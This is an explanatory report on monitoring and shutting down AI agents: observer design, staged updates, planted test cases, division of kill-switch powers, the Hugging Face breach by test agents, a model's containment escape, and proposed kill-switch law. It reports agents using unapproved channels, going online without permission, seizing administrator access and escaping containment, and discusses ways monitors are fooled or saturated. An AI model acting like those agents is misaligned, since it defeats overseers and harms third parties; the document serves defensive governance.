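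The update was a small file of detection rules that required the software to examine 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's automatic checker also had a fault and passed the file. The error crashed whole computers because Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the whole system. Customers could delay new versions of the program but not these rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once to respond quickly to new attacks.

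CrowdStrike has since released such files in stages and given customers more control over their timing. If the faulty file had first gone to 1 percent of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The same approach suits an AI observer. A new version could first run alongside the old one without the power to act, then take over 1 percent of the runs, and later the rest. Staging delays protection against new threats, so urgent fixes need a faster route, though even these should go to a few runs first.

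Giving the observer minimal permissions limits the damage from faults that testing misses. It only needs to read the joined record and send the shutdown controller commands to pause particular runs. It doesn't need access to the customer database or the power to stop the whole fleet on its own.

The controller can also limit how many runs the observer may pause each hour. At 109 alarms a day, the observer normally pauses four or five an hour. With a limit of 30, a faulty version that flagged every run would pause 30 in an hour instead of more than 400. Once the observer reached the limit, the controller would call an engineer and block only actions that are hard to reverse. Without that block, an intruder could trigger enough pauses to reach the limit and then act freely.

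### Provoked false stops

An attacker might be able to harm the company without breaking into it, by making the observer stop its agents. For example, an extortionist could send customer messages that look like attacks. At the earlier figure of $2,000 per false stop, 100 provoked stops would cost $200,000. In a fail-closed design, an attacker could also halt the agents by disabling the observer.

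Provoked false alarms can also hide a real attack. In the earlier example, 9 of 109 daily alarms were real, and stopping the agent was worthwhile if an alarm had at least about a 1 percent chance of being correct. About 800 additional provoked alarms a day would lower the average chance below 1 percent, and a company that applied the rule mechanically would then ignore the real alarms too.

A company that uses an observer should assess alarms based on text from outsiders separately from alarms based on what an agent has done. A suspicious message alone might justify setting the conversation aside for a person to read. If the agent then tries to export the customer database, the observer has much stronger grounds for pausing the run. The company should also make each pause easy to reverse.

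Stops imposed by the model provider may be harder to reverse. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its API has no general way to resume a conversation that the company's monitoring has stopped, and customers should not automatically retry the blocked work. Checkpoints saved outside the conversation would limit how much work is lost.

### Fixed rules beneath the model

The company can enforce some rules without relying on a model's judgment. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tests "symbolic guardrails", ordinary program code that checks each tool call and rejects those that break a rule. In a simulated airline, the original tool for cancelling a ticket needed only the ticket number. The guarded version also requires the customer's ID and rejects the call unless the ticket belongs to that customer.

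Hidden instructions can't make such a check grant an exception, but it can still fail if its rule or the information it receives is wrong. For example, an agent could supply the wrong customer ID, so the program should take the ID from the login system. The study assumes that its guardrails prevent violations by design and measures violations only without them, so it doesn't show how often programmers write the rules incorrectly.

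A program can enforce "delete no more than 100 customer records without an engineer's approval", but not "don't mislead customers", because that takes judgment. The observer should handle the rules that need judgment, while the program enforces the fixed rules and continues to do so when the observer fails.

### Planted cases and drills

An observer can break without anyone noticing until it is needed. Engineers have long had this problem with industrial safety systems, which may stand idle for years. They test them at regular intervals and use a simple approximation:

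*share of time broken ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2*

The division by two reflects that a failure happens, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose the observer silently breaks once a year, each test reveals the fault and the company repairs it at once. A working observer catches nine harmful runs a day, so the interval between tests makes a large difference:

| Tests | Share of time broken | Extra harmful runs missed per year |
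|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 4.2% | 137 |
| Weekly | 1.0% | 32 |
| Daily | 0.14% | 4 or 5 |

The company can test the observer daily by planting a harmless imitation of a harmful run among the real ones. For example, the deployer might appear to publish a folder of invented customer addresses. The imitation should pass through the same logs, filters and alarms as real work, because a test sent directly to the observer would not reveal a broken log. The company should vary the tests, since an observer that recognises them may treat them differently.

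Drills test the people and the switch as well. The company could cut off the observer's provider without warning, or simulate a false alarm that stops every agent on a copy of its systems and time the restart. It should hold some drills at night, when fewer engineers are available. It should tell engineers that an alarm was a drill only after they respond, or they may start to assume that every alarm is a drill.

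### An observer without goals of its own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed an observer that would have no reason to protect other models. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely events are without trying to cause any of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a formal argument for its safety.

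One of the design's two main ideas is to record most text as something that someone said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The system would record this as evidence that the company made the statement, and treat whether the product is safe as a separate question. An observer built this way might be harder to mislead, because it would treat a worker's report that "the engineer approved this" as a claim to check.

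The second idea is that training never rewards the system, called the Predictor, for what happens as a result of its answers. It learns only to explain a fixed set of data, so it would get no reward if a false "safe" verdict kept another model running.

As a guardrail, the Predictor compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does not:

*block if log(odds of harm when acting) − log(odds of harm when not acting) > α*

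Suppose publishing a folder raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 2 percent. The odds rise about twentyfold, so their natural logarithm rises by about 3.0. A threshold α of 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold rise in the odds, blocks the action. Because the rule measures relative risk, a rise from 5 to 52 percent gives about the same result, although it adds far more expected harm. A company would therefore also need to consider the absolute size of the risk.

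To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them. They prove that, if these and other assumptions hold, the probability of training producing one by accident is small.

The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the proof doesn't by itself establish the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. Even if everything works, Scientist AI could still go offline or receive a faulty update, so it would need the same permissions,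 tests and staged updates as any other observer.

Companies can't use LawZero's observer yet. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a largely promotional article from November 2026.

### Who watches the observer

The company could add a second observer to watch the first, and a third to watch the second, but shared errors limit the benefit. In the earlier model of correlated votes, if any observer can order a stop, adding a third observer cuts misses only from 3.3 to 2.7 percent, and adding more can't bring them below 2.6 percent. The third observer also raises false stops from 1.7 to about 2.5 percent.

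The regress can end in checks that are simpler than the observer and don't rely on a model's judgment. A timer can detect whether the keep-alive signal has arrived, and the permission system can block changes to the observer's settings. An ordinary program can compare the observer's verdicts on planted cases with the known answers. Engineers can inspect these parts more thoroughly than anyone can yet inspect a large model.

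*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests a more ambitious version, in which an AI system proves that its designs are safe and methods that don't use AI check the proofs. This could work for narrow properties, such as whether a script changes only one table. But any such proof depends on a description of the world, and a correct proof about the wrong table would not protect the customers.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a mathematical limit on programs that guard a language model capable of producing any finite text. Such a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof does not show how often a guard will make mistakes in practice.

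The company can sometimes avoid this limit by moving the check into the database. No program can read every possible script and decide correctly whether it will ever delete more than 100 customer records, but the database can count deletions as they happen and refuse any after the 100th. An engineer can test that counter in an afternoon by trying to delete 101 records from a copy of the database.

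## Who decides inside the organisation running the agents

On June 27, 2026, a security monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm, which staff traced to AI agents taking an internal hacking test called ExploitGym. The tool had detected a real problem, but the on-call staff who investigated advised that the test did not need to stop, and the agents continued. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

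OpenAI published the sequence of events in a technical report that August:

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use an unapproved channel to reach other agents, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the channel |
| June 27 | The alarm came from agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
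| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about | The hacking tests resumed |
| July 19–20 | A new alarm led to evidence linking the agents to the breach | Staff stopped the active tests |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

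OpenAI's decision to restart the tests in July was probably at least as important as its decision not to stop the test on June 27. Stopping then might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could have restarted the test too soon, which is roughly what happened in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand the wider implications of the agents' communication and internet access when the tests resumed.

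Many accounts of the breach blamed "rogue" agents. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) objects that this label obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up helping the company defend itself. The timeline supports these critics, since people decided to continue the test in June and to resume testing in July.

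### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. Its monitors now notify security and research staff, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and whoever answers can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish that the alarm is false within 30 minutes. In August, it was working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

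The company is also writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour requires escalation and which teams must respond. The protocol will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

Under the new 30-minute rule, the agents pause unless somebody shows that the alarm is false. In June, somebody had to find a reason to stop them. The new rule would probably have led to a pause on June 27, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

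But a company with such a rule needs to define a false alarm carefully. In a hacking test, signs of hacking may look like normal results, and staff may dismiss an alarm once they know which test caused it. An alarm should count as false only if the activity didn't happen or the agents had permission for it.

The rule also gives agents a lot of time to do harm. Even if everyone meets both targets, agents could keep running for an hour after the activity is discovered. The faulty address script would damage 30,000 addresses during the 30 minutes of deliberation alone. The company could avoid this damage by having the observer pause the run first, then giving the engineer 30 minutes to review it.

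A deadline for decisions doesn't help if the kill switch doesn't work. On September 20, less than a month after OpenAI published the rule, a research model escaped a restricted training environment. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that monitors can either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. Letting monitors pause jobs directly matters more than making the switch faster, because waiting for people to decide can take far longer than 35 seconds.

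### Four ways to share the decision

A company can divide the decision between the observer and people in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost of false alarms | Who is accountable | Effect of fatigue and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observer advises and a person stops | Minutes to hours | Low, because a person can dismiss them | The person who received the warning | Tired staff ignore warnings, and the agents continue |
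| The observer pauses and a person confirms | Seconds | Moderate, because each one delays a run | The person who resumes or ends the run | Staff may resume runs out of habit |
| The observer stops and a person may restart | Seconds | High, because each one may waste a run's work | Whoever gave the observer this authority and set its threshold | Agents stay off until someone has time, and pressure grows to weaken the observer |
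| Several parties must agree to stop | As slow as the last reply | Lowest | Everyone, so perhaps nobody in practice | One absent or tired person can prevent a stop |

Tired people tend to do whatever takes the least effort, which here means doing nothing. If the observer only advises, the agents then keep running. If it stops the run itself, they stay off, which is usually safer, although an interrupted job can also do harm.

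When the observer pauses a run and asks for confirmation, the pause's value as a check depends largely on how easy it is to resume. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions lets the user decide whether to resume, and the user may have a deadline to meet. The organisation running the agents could require the user to name the authorised action that explains the alarm before resuming, which takes more thought than clicking a button.

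In the earlier cost example, pausing for review was cheaper than stopping at once, but that advantage would disappear if fatigue raised the share of harmful runs that the engineer wrongly releases from 5 to about 10 percent. A company that relies on this arrangement therefore needs to measure its engineers' error rate, for instance with planted test cases.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also warn that people who are constantly asked for approval get used to the requests and consent superficially. They recommend focusing people's attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect others.

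Requiring several parties to agree is a poor way to order an urgent stop. If three people each answer within 15 minutes 90 percent of the time, and their delays are independent, all three will do so only 73 percent of the time. Each may also assume that the others have looked carefully, as agents seemed to do in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

Requiring agreement works better for restarts, where delay is usually less dangerous and a second reviewer may catch the first one's mistake. As with observers, two reviewers help most if they don't tend to miss the same problems. A second approver at OpenAI in July would have helped most if they had known what the team saw in late May.

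When the observer stops a run by itself, no person has made that decision, so accountability falls on the people who chose the observer, set its threshold and gave it the authority to act. The company needs to record who they are, because public documents about agent systems seldom make such arrangements clear. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, product documents and similar sources. Forty of them clearly described how agents use tools and 37 described monitoring records, but only six showed where someone could intervene and four showed whether the checker was independent. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

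The company can use different arrangements for different risks. The observer could advise on mistakes in product descriptions, pause the deployer before it deletes records, and stop it if it starts sending customer data to an unfamiliar server. Restarting it could then require two people to agree.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have dealt with the same problem for longer, because trading software can lose money faster than people can react. On August 1, 2012, a faulty order router at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million.

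Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that would stop the orders. At that morning's average rate, the faulty trades would have exceeded the limit in about a second. The main risk-monitoring tool relied entirely on people to watch it. It did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

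Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which spread the fault to those servers. Staff would probably have avoided this mistake if they had been allowed to disconnect the router before diagnosing it.

A 30-minute rule would have been far too slow for Knight, because the whole incident lasted only 45 minutes. The time people have to decide should depend on how fast the harm grows. When it grows this quickly, software has to stop the system before anyone reviews the case. Knight already used automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for some strategies in one trading group.

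Knight's controls were inadequate even though the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Dividing control of the switch

"Control of the switch" covers five powers, which different people can hold. Three apply to a particular run: triggering a stop, overriding one by letting the run continue despite a warning, and restarting the agents after someone has dealt with the problem. The other two apply to the observer itself: setting its threshold, and changing or replacing it.

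In the example company, the product team runs the planner, coder and deployer and has to meet their deadlines. The security team is responsible for preventing harm. The observer's vendor supplies the model, and an outside auditor checks the whole arrangement. The company could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Product team | Security team | Observer's vendor | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
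| Set the threshold | Estimates the cost of false stops | Decides | Explains what the scores mean | Checks the estimates against past cases |
| Trigger a stop | May stop its own agents | May stop any agent, and authorises the observer to stop some | None | None |
| Override a stop | May request it | Decides, for one run and a limited time | None | Reviews overrides afterwards |
| Restart the agents | Fixes the fault and confirms that it has | Gives final approval | None | Reviews a sample |
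| Change or replace the observer | Receives notice and may object | Decides after testing | Offers new versions but can't install them | Tests them on cases the vendor hasn't seen |

#### Setting the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold for stopping an agent can effectively disable the observer without switching it off. The product team knows best how much harm a false stop does, but it also benefits from fewer stops. It could overstate the harm to justify a threshold so high that the observer hardly ever stops an agent. The security team should therefore set the threshold and ask the product team for evidence of the harm.

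The market access rule keeps a similar decision away from the people who want to trade. A broker that lets a customer send orders to an exchange through its systems must have controls that limit the customer's financial risk. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so the customer can't raise its own credit limit.

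The security team is biased too, since false stops do little to disrupt its own work. The company should report false stops alongside misses and let a manager above both teams settle disputes about the threshold. The existing threshold should stay in force until the manager decides.

#### Triggering a stop

More people should be able to stop the agents than to restart them, because failing to stop an agent when necessary often does much more harm than stopping one by mistake. The product team should be able to stop its own agents, since it may notice a fault before the observer does. Only the security team should be able to stop the whole fleet, because that would interrupt everyone's work.

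The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which covers firms that trade by algorithm, similarly requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor it in real time. The risk function can be an outside company, but it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds.

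The regulation also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It also needs a policy on using the kill function. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the function or be able to reach someone who does at all times.

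A kill function for agents is harder to build than one for trading, because an agent's half-finished job can do more damage than a cancelled order. Someone outside the team running the agents must still be able to shut them down, just as someone outside the trading desk must be able to stop its trading.

The vendor that supplies the observer model doesn't need the authority to stop the company's agents. Its staff don't know which interruptions would hurt customers, and an intruder at the vendor could misuse that authority. The observer should act under the authority of the company's security team and within limits the team has set.

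#### Overriding a stop

Sometimes the company will have a good reason to let a run continue after an alarm. For example, an agent may trigger an alarm by deleting thousands of duplicate test records that an engineer told it to delete. The product team can explain this, but it should not approve its own request to continue the run, especially when a deadline is close.

The EU regulation has a similar procedure for orders that a firm's controls have blocked. The firm may override the block only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade. The risk function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it.

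Overrides should also expire automatically. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, asks firms whether automated controls reverse temporary changes to customers' credit limits. If an engineer exempts the deployer from a deletion limit for one job and forgets to cancel the exemption, the next harmful deletion could get through. An exemption that covers only that job and expires after an hour avoids this.

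#### Restarting the agents

The company should require both the product team and the security team to approve a restart, because the product team knows whether it has fixed the fault and the security team can better judge whether the agents are safe to run again. Before approving, the security team should check the whole company for earlier reports about the same agents, because OpenAI's leaders lacked such information in July.

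Restarting the agents should also require a deliberate decision. Under the EU regulation, a trading system that has repeated the same strategy a preset number of times must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated staff member re-enables it. After the observer stops an agent chain, the chain could likewise stay off until a designated staff member restarts it.

OpenAI now restores models one workload at a time, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review.

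#### Changing or replacing the observer

The security team should decide when to install a new version of the observer, after testing it on known cases. A vendor that can change the observer without permission can also change which runs it stops. The security team should tell the product team before an update, since the new version may cause more false stops.

Under the precedent from trading, a firm may use outside technology but remains responsible. SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that brokers may use another company's risk controls if that company is independent of the customer and the broker alone controls the settings. Brokers must also check the technology themselves rather than rely only on the supplier's assurances.

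The staff may not count a supplier as independent if it has a significant business relationship with the customer, even if the two have different owners. By analogy, a company that buys an observer from provider B should check whether provider B earns much of its revenue from provider A. The company should also keep control of the observer's settings itself.

#### What the auditor should do

The auditor should have no power to stop or restart agents, because an auditor with that power would have to judge its own decisions. It needs access to records of every threshold change, stop, override and restart, and permission to test the observer without warning the teams that run it.

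These tests need to check what happens when part of the system fails, as well as whether controls exist. Before the 2012 incident, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An auditor at the example company should therefore use a copy of the systems to simulate what would happen if the deployer ignored its instructions.

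The auditor should report to someone senior enough to overrule both teams. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that it wrongly said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. A signature is more useful if the executive also has to see the results of recent tests, including how long the last stop took and who approved the restart.

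## Shutdown powers of AI providers and governments

Outsiders can stop the example company's agents no matter how the company divides control of its own switch. Provider A can cut off the model that the planner, coder and deployer run on. Provider B can withdraw the observer, which also halts the agents if the design is fail-closed. A government can order either provider to take these steps, or forbid the company from using a model.

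| Who can stop the agents | Reason to have the power | Likely error or abuse |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It knows the work and can bring it to a safe state | It stops too late, because stopping costs it money |
| Provider A | It can see misuse spread over many customers | It blocks legitimate work, or threatens withdrawal to get its way |
| Provider B | It must be able to withdraw a faulty model | It halts agents it knows nothing about, or leaves them unwatched |
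| A government | It can act when companies won't | It stops too much on weak evidence, or punishes a critic |

A provider's shutdown would also stop less of the work than the company's own. Like the commercial kill switches, it would leave the deployer's address script running, and the deployer could not help repair the damage.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two US courts have disagreed about whether a supplier's influence over its own model endangers the customer. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. The department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop its terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

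On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls it the first such designation of an American company. A government can also try to keep a model running. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

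One of the Pentagon's stated fears was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude remotely. An internal memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations. Michael later said that Anthropic had suggested in a negotiation that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions to its restrictions, which could be unworkable in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

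In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it runs on the department's systems. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts, and its two restrictions were only contractual. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but left the department free to choose another vendor.

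On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

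Even without a remote switch, any AI supplier can still influence its model through training, and testing may miss a hidden fault. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the appeals ruling troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors.

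On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided on the petition by November 20, so the ruling still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

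The example company is more exposed to its suppliers than the Pentagon was, because provider A hosts the workers' model and can cut it off at any time. The commercial version of Claude also has real-time safeguards that can block legitimate work. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. An observer that runs on the company's own machines avoids this exposure, but then the company can't rely on a provider to shut the observer down if an intruder takes it over.

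### Planning for the loss of a model

Customers can lose a model within hours. After Trump's February order, the federal personnel office immediately blocked Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. On March 2, three days after the order, the health department told employees to look for dependencies and alternatives. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

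On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic trained a new filter against the bypass that had prompted the order, then restored access in stages, finishing on July 1.

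TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a sudden shutdown threatens business continuity unless customers can switch to another model. Suppose a company runs its worker agents on provider A's model and its observer on provider B's. If A's model becomes unavailable and the company moves the workers to B, the workers and the observer will run on the same model. The company then loses model independence just as its agents start working on an unfamiliar model. To avoid this, it needs a third model in reserve, for either the workers or the observer.

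The company should also test its reserve models before an emergency, because it set the observer's threshold using past runs of the old workers, and new workers may make different mistakes or write differently. It should replay recorded jobs with each combination of worker and observer it might use, and set a threshold for each.

Even a mediocre reserve observer is worth having. The observer in the earlier example caught nine of the ten harmful runs each day. If provider B's model became unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, and there were no reserve, another 171 harmful runs would go through, at a cost of about $34 million. With a reserve that misses 30 percent of harmful runs instead of 10 percent, only 38 more would go through than with the usual observer, at a cost of $7.6 million.

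The company's rollback procedure also has to work without the missing model, so it should rely on ordinary programs and written instructions for engineers.

Companies that sell to the US government may also have to give up a model that works well. In his February announcement, Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The California court found that he had no legal authority for such a broad ban. After the appeals ruling, however, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. If the example company had such contracts, it might therefore lose its observer.

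### Why companies may not use their own switch

Government shutdown orders can be very disruptive, but the companies that run the models may be unwilling to shut them down themselves. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, interviewed in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, thinks a local switch is probably technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. However, he argues that companies have little incentive to use a switch even when they have one, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors.

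The earlier cost threshold shows how a company's decision can be distorted when others bear most of the harm. If a false stop costs $2,000 and a correct stop prevents $200,000 of harm, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about 1 percent. If the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, with the rest falling mostly on customers and strangers, its own threshold is $2,000 / ($2,000 + $20,000), or about 9 percent. It would ignore an alarm with an 8 percent chance of being right, even though stopping would be better for everyone taken together.

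In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports kill switch laws, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. This is a good reason to have a kill switch, but a weaker reason to use it when it is unclear whether an agent should be stopped. Customers may like knowing that a provider can shut down its agents, but still leave if it does so often.

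A government official may make the opposite mistake and stop agents too readily, because the official may be blamed for a disaster but doesn't pay for interrupted work. If the official counted only a tenth of the cost of a false stop, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent, and almost any alarm would seem to justify a shutdown. Government power can correct a company's reluctance to stop, but it therefore needs rules on evidence, scope and appeal.

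The June order had few such rules. The government pointed to a way around Fable 5's safeguards but did not disclose a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a clear and fair process set out in law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, complains that the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown (Lieu, 2026, in *AI is already too powerful*).

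### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. It would require large providers to be able to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to providers that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would review these definitions every year. Providers A and B might both qualify, but the example company would not, because it uses the models without selling access to them.

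Four kinds of event count as an incident:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing safety restrictions without permission or gaining access to its own parameters.

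The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion might cover the Hugging Face breach, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill, because the agents broke in during a test. The wording doesn't make clear whether the exclusion still applies once agents have left the controlled environment.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred. Weak safeguards alone would not be enough. The bill therefore might not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, although Lieu uses that episode to argue for the bill.

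An order could require a provider to suspend particular accounts, cut off users' access, stop the model from answering, or shut it down. The provider would have to be able to do all of these. When setting the technical requirements, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu describes the approach as restricting the model first and shutting it down only if milder measures would not be enough, but the text requires only that the action be "proportionate" to the incident.

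After receiving an order, the provider would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The provider could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The provider could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the same court that heard Anthropic's case.

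Disobeying an order could cost a provider up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger fine would ruin a provider that barely met the revenue threshold and earned about $1.4 million a day. But if a provider earned $20 billion a year from its model, or about $55 million a day, defying a shutdown could cost it less than obeying. The government could also sue, which might matter more to such a provider than the fine.

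The bill does not require any monitoring, whether by an independent observer or by the provider itself. Providers would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a provider that monitored its models less would have less to report. The bill also does not require a provider to use its shutdown switch before the government orders it to, so the incentive problem largely remains. It sets no end date for a shutdown order and no conditions for a restart.

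The bill was still in committee in mid-September. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, a supporter quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) hoped the next Congress would advance it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by early January 2027. Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation, although Giella describes AI as one of the few subjects with bipartisan support.

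### Rival bills and the EU's stop button

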